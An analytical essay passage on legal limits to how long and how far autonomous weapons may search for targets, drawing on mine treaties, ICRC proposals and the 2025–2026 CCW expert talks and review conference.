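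The main weakness of a mission limit is that the commander it restrains is also the one who sets it. The drone was still within the commander's own limits when it struck among the villagers' cars, and US policy would also leave those limits to her. A law could go further and require her, for example, to record before launch how old her information is, which strikes she would refuse and why she chose the end time. Investigators could then judge whether a reasonable commander would have chosen the same end time.

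On the feast day, a duty to stop works if a scout reports the early market and the commander has a radio link to the drone. She then ends the search at 6.30, as IHL already obliges her to do where feasible. But she can't end it if the enemy jams the link, and without a scout she never learns that she should. Because the duty begins only when she learns of a change, it can't deal with an assessment that has gone stale without her knowing.

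Lawmakers could reverse the default, so that the weapon stops unless a person renews the assessment at set intervals. This would still be a time limit, and someone would have to choose its length. With five-minute intervals, the jammed drone would shut down at 6.05. Once the market was open, even five minutes would be too long, because there would be a 99% chance of at least one unseen arrival between renewals. The submarine captain would need a longer interval, because transmitting every five minutes could reveal the submarine's position. The captain would probably let the search lapse, although nothing relevant had changed at sea.

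### Clocks in mine law

Governments have chosen such numbers before. The 1907 Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". An anchored mine has no deadline but must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. The delegates had in mind the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, whose mines had gone on sinking civilian boats after the fighting ended. China told the conference that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

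The one-hour limit starts when control is lost, not at launch, so a weapon under continuous control could search all day. Under this rule, the drone in the commander's original mission would have shut down at 7.00, forty minutes before its strike. If she had kept a working link until 6.30, it could have kept searching until 7.30.

The 1907 rule's one-hour limit also keeps the area small for a loose mine, which drifts less than four kilometres in that time in a two-knot current. But a drone flying at 100 km/h could travel 100 kilometres in an hour, so applying the rule to drones would require adding a geographic boundary.

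In 1996 states agreed on much longer clocks for land mines, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty on weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under it. The protocol's deadlines apply to anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas:

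- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement.
- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. No more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, all of them may be live for the first 30 days, up to 1,000 after that, and up to ten after 120 days. Hand-laid mines need no time limit inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and that a fence or other barrier closes to civilians. The army must normally clear them before it leaves. So the protocol lets an army use a mine for longer if it keeps civilians away from it. States could also put off meeting the deadlines for up to nine years.

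Many governments soon decided that self-destruct timers weren't enough. The 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines has no exception for mines that destroy themselves. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for self-destructing mines that protect its anti-tank mines. Other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

Supporters of the ban, including the ICRC, argued that a self-destructing mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child during the month when it is live. A farmer can't tell whether a buried mine has shut down, so he has to stay off the field. Armies can scatter these mines by the thousand, and some of the self-destruct mechanisms will fail. They also said a complete ban is easier to police because any newly laid mine is evidence of a violation, whereas under the 1996 rules somebody has to find out which kind of mine it was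 and whether the fence was standing.

Most of the world's governments considered a 30-day limit on anti-personnel mines and judged it insufficient. But some countries, including Russia and China, stayed outside the ban on these mines, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it.

Their strongest objection was to the mine's target profile. A timer limits how long a mine remains dangerous, but the mine can still kill a child on the first day. The objection therefore applies to autonomous weapons that target people, but much less to a drone that reliably recognizes tanks. Limiting that drone to a short search removes a larger share of the danger.

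Mine law also shows that a deadline needs a maximum failure rate. The 1996 protocol allows one mine in ten to miss its first deadline. If one drone in ten kept searching after its timer ran out, a commander who released fifty before the market opened would still have about five over the town after it opened.

### The ICRC's limits without numbers

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and at what scale, including how many strikes it can make. It also wants governments to limit the situations in which these weapons are used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and to require that people can supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time.

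A limit on the number of strikes reduces a risk that a time limit would not. Suppose that each strike has an independent 1% chance of being one the commander would have refused. If fifty drones each strike once within ten minutes, there is a 39% chance of at least one such strike.

The limit on situations of use would rule out the mission over the town, so nobody would need to work out how many minutes were acceptable there. How the limit would apply at sea is less clear. If it were read literally, one fishing boat in 10,000 km² would be enough to forbid the captain's search, so the ICRC would have to decide how empty an area must be.

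The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to add two provisions to the text they were then discussing. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, which would rule out civilian vehicles borrowed for military use.

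The ICRC gives no numbers for these limits. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said during the last week of the talks that the draft measures set no precise limit on the size of the area or the maximum time, and were therefore already a minimum that governments shouldn't weaken further. That is a fair argument against weakening them, but it also means that the ICRC was defending a type of mission limit, with the figures to be set by somebody other than the lawmakers.

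### From the December draft to the September report

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts under the CCW worked on a "rolling text", a draft list of elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, had the fullest wording on time and area of any version. Under it, states should ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A separate measure would limit the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects". Under another, users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself, or both.

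The draft used "should" for all these measures. It used stronger language to prohibit using these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This prohibition doesn't mention minutes or kilometres, but it could work as a time limit. If the commander can't anticipate what her drone will do after the market opens, she may not let it keep searching that long. But the rule leaves her to decide when she can no longer anticipate the drone's effects.

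The table follows these provisions through to the report that the group adopted by consensus in September 2026.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | July to early September 2026 | Adopted report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on duration and area | In, without figures | In, without figures | Probably in, without figures |
| Limit on the number of strikes | In | Out by the final week | No sign of a return |
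| A defined perimeter | In | Apparently no longer a separate measure | No sign of a return |
| Restriction to military targets | In, as "military objects" | Out by July | No sign of a return |
| Ban on use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | In | In | Probably in |
| Predictability and reliability | Not in the measures on use | In, as a requirement | Out |

The entries for the adopted report rest partly on what participants said about it. The Chair explained his revised draft on 3 September, the day before the formal adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that part of the paragraph on control measures was essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, clarified somewhat to make it operational. That report called on states, when necessary, to limit the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. His statement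 is good evidence that duration and area were still in the text at that stage, but not of how strongly the final clause was worded.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does not list duration or area among the losses. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

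Losing the requirement that a weapon work predictably matters for long searches. The ICRC had paired that requirement with the prohibition on effects that users can't anticipate. Without it, the prohibition may still apply, but an army has less guidance in the text on what it must know about a weapon before relying on it for two hours.

The Chair later summarized what the group had agreed, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a description of the weapons, an affirmation that IHL applies together with related prohibitions, and a requirement of control and human judgment with measures for exercising it. He also listed steps to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

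According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair also stated for the record before the adoption that a "specific group of targets" in the description means one that the people behind the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The text therefore probably covers the commander's drone.

### Whether the measures are optional

The ICRC told the group that every measure should apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Canada argued instead that the measures should depend on the circumstances and that states shouldn't be obliged to apply them all together. Under Canada's approach, an army might give its drone a timer and decide that it didn't need a strict geographic boundary.

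Bangladesh complained about phrases such as "can limit", which it feared would make safeguards optional. The ICRC accepted that the word "can" meant the text required only that a user be able to do the things listed. A drone with an adjustable timer would meet that requirement even if the commander set the timer to its maximum every time.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It said this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That is a good objection to requiring a person to intervene in every case, but it has less force against limits on time and area, because an air-defence gun protects a small area and can easily operate within both limits.

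Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might think it required "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Its delegate said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. This position is compatible with a time limit on a mission, since an end time is an operating parameter, but not with a general duty to keep supervising the weapon after activation.

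Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused the term "human control" at the March session. It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations thought too weak to protect civilians. Their objection was reasonable for long searches. A commander may sincerely believe that the district will stay quiet until eight, and decide carefully, but we can't tell from her good faith alone whether her belief was reasonable. "Care" may require more, depending on how one reads it.

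Russia said after the adoption that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that IHL already applies in full and that these weapons could reduce harm. It also called human control important, but said that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. Under that approach, each state could set its own maximum search time, or set none.

Türkiye read a reservation into the record on the last evening. It agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't change existing ones. It reads "must" in the text as reflecting duties that each state already has, and it noted that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I. It also said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control", so weapons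 could still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

None of the four governments rejected the idea that a commander should set limits before launch. They mainly resisted the idea that an international text could require her to keep control afterwards, or could prescribe the limits for their armed forces.

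### Two more years

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement.

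As part of the compromise, the conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts now have two years to produce an instrument. They will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

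The experts could therefore finish in 2028 with a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing. Whether the result binds states will matter less for the length of searches if the wording stays as general as it was in September. If a binding protocol contained only a general duty to limit duration and area, the commander could again write down two hours and a hundred square kilometres and meet that duty. A lawyer challenging her search would have to rely on the prohibition on effects that she couldn't anticipate, and show that she should have known at six o'clock that she couldn't anticipate them.
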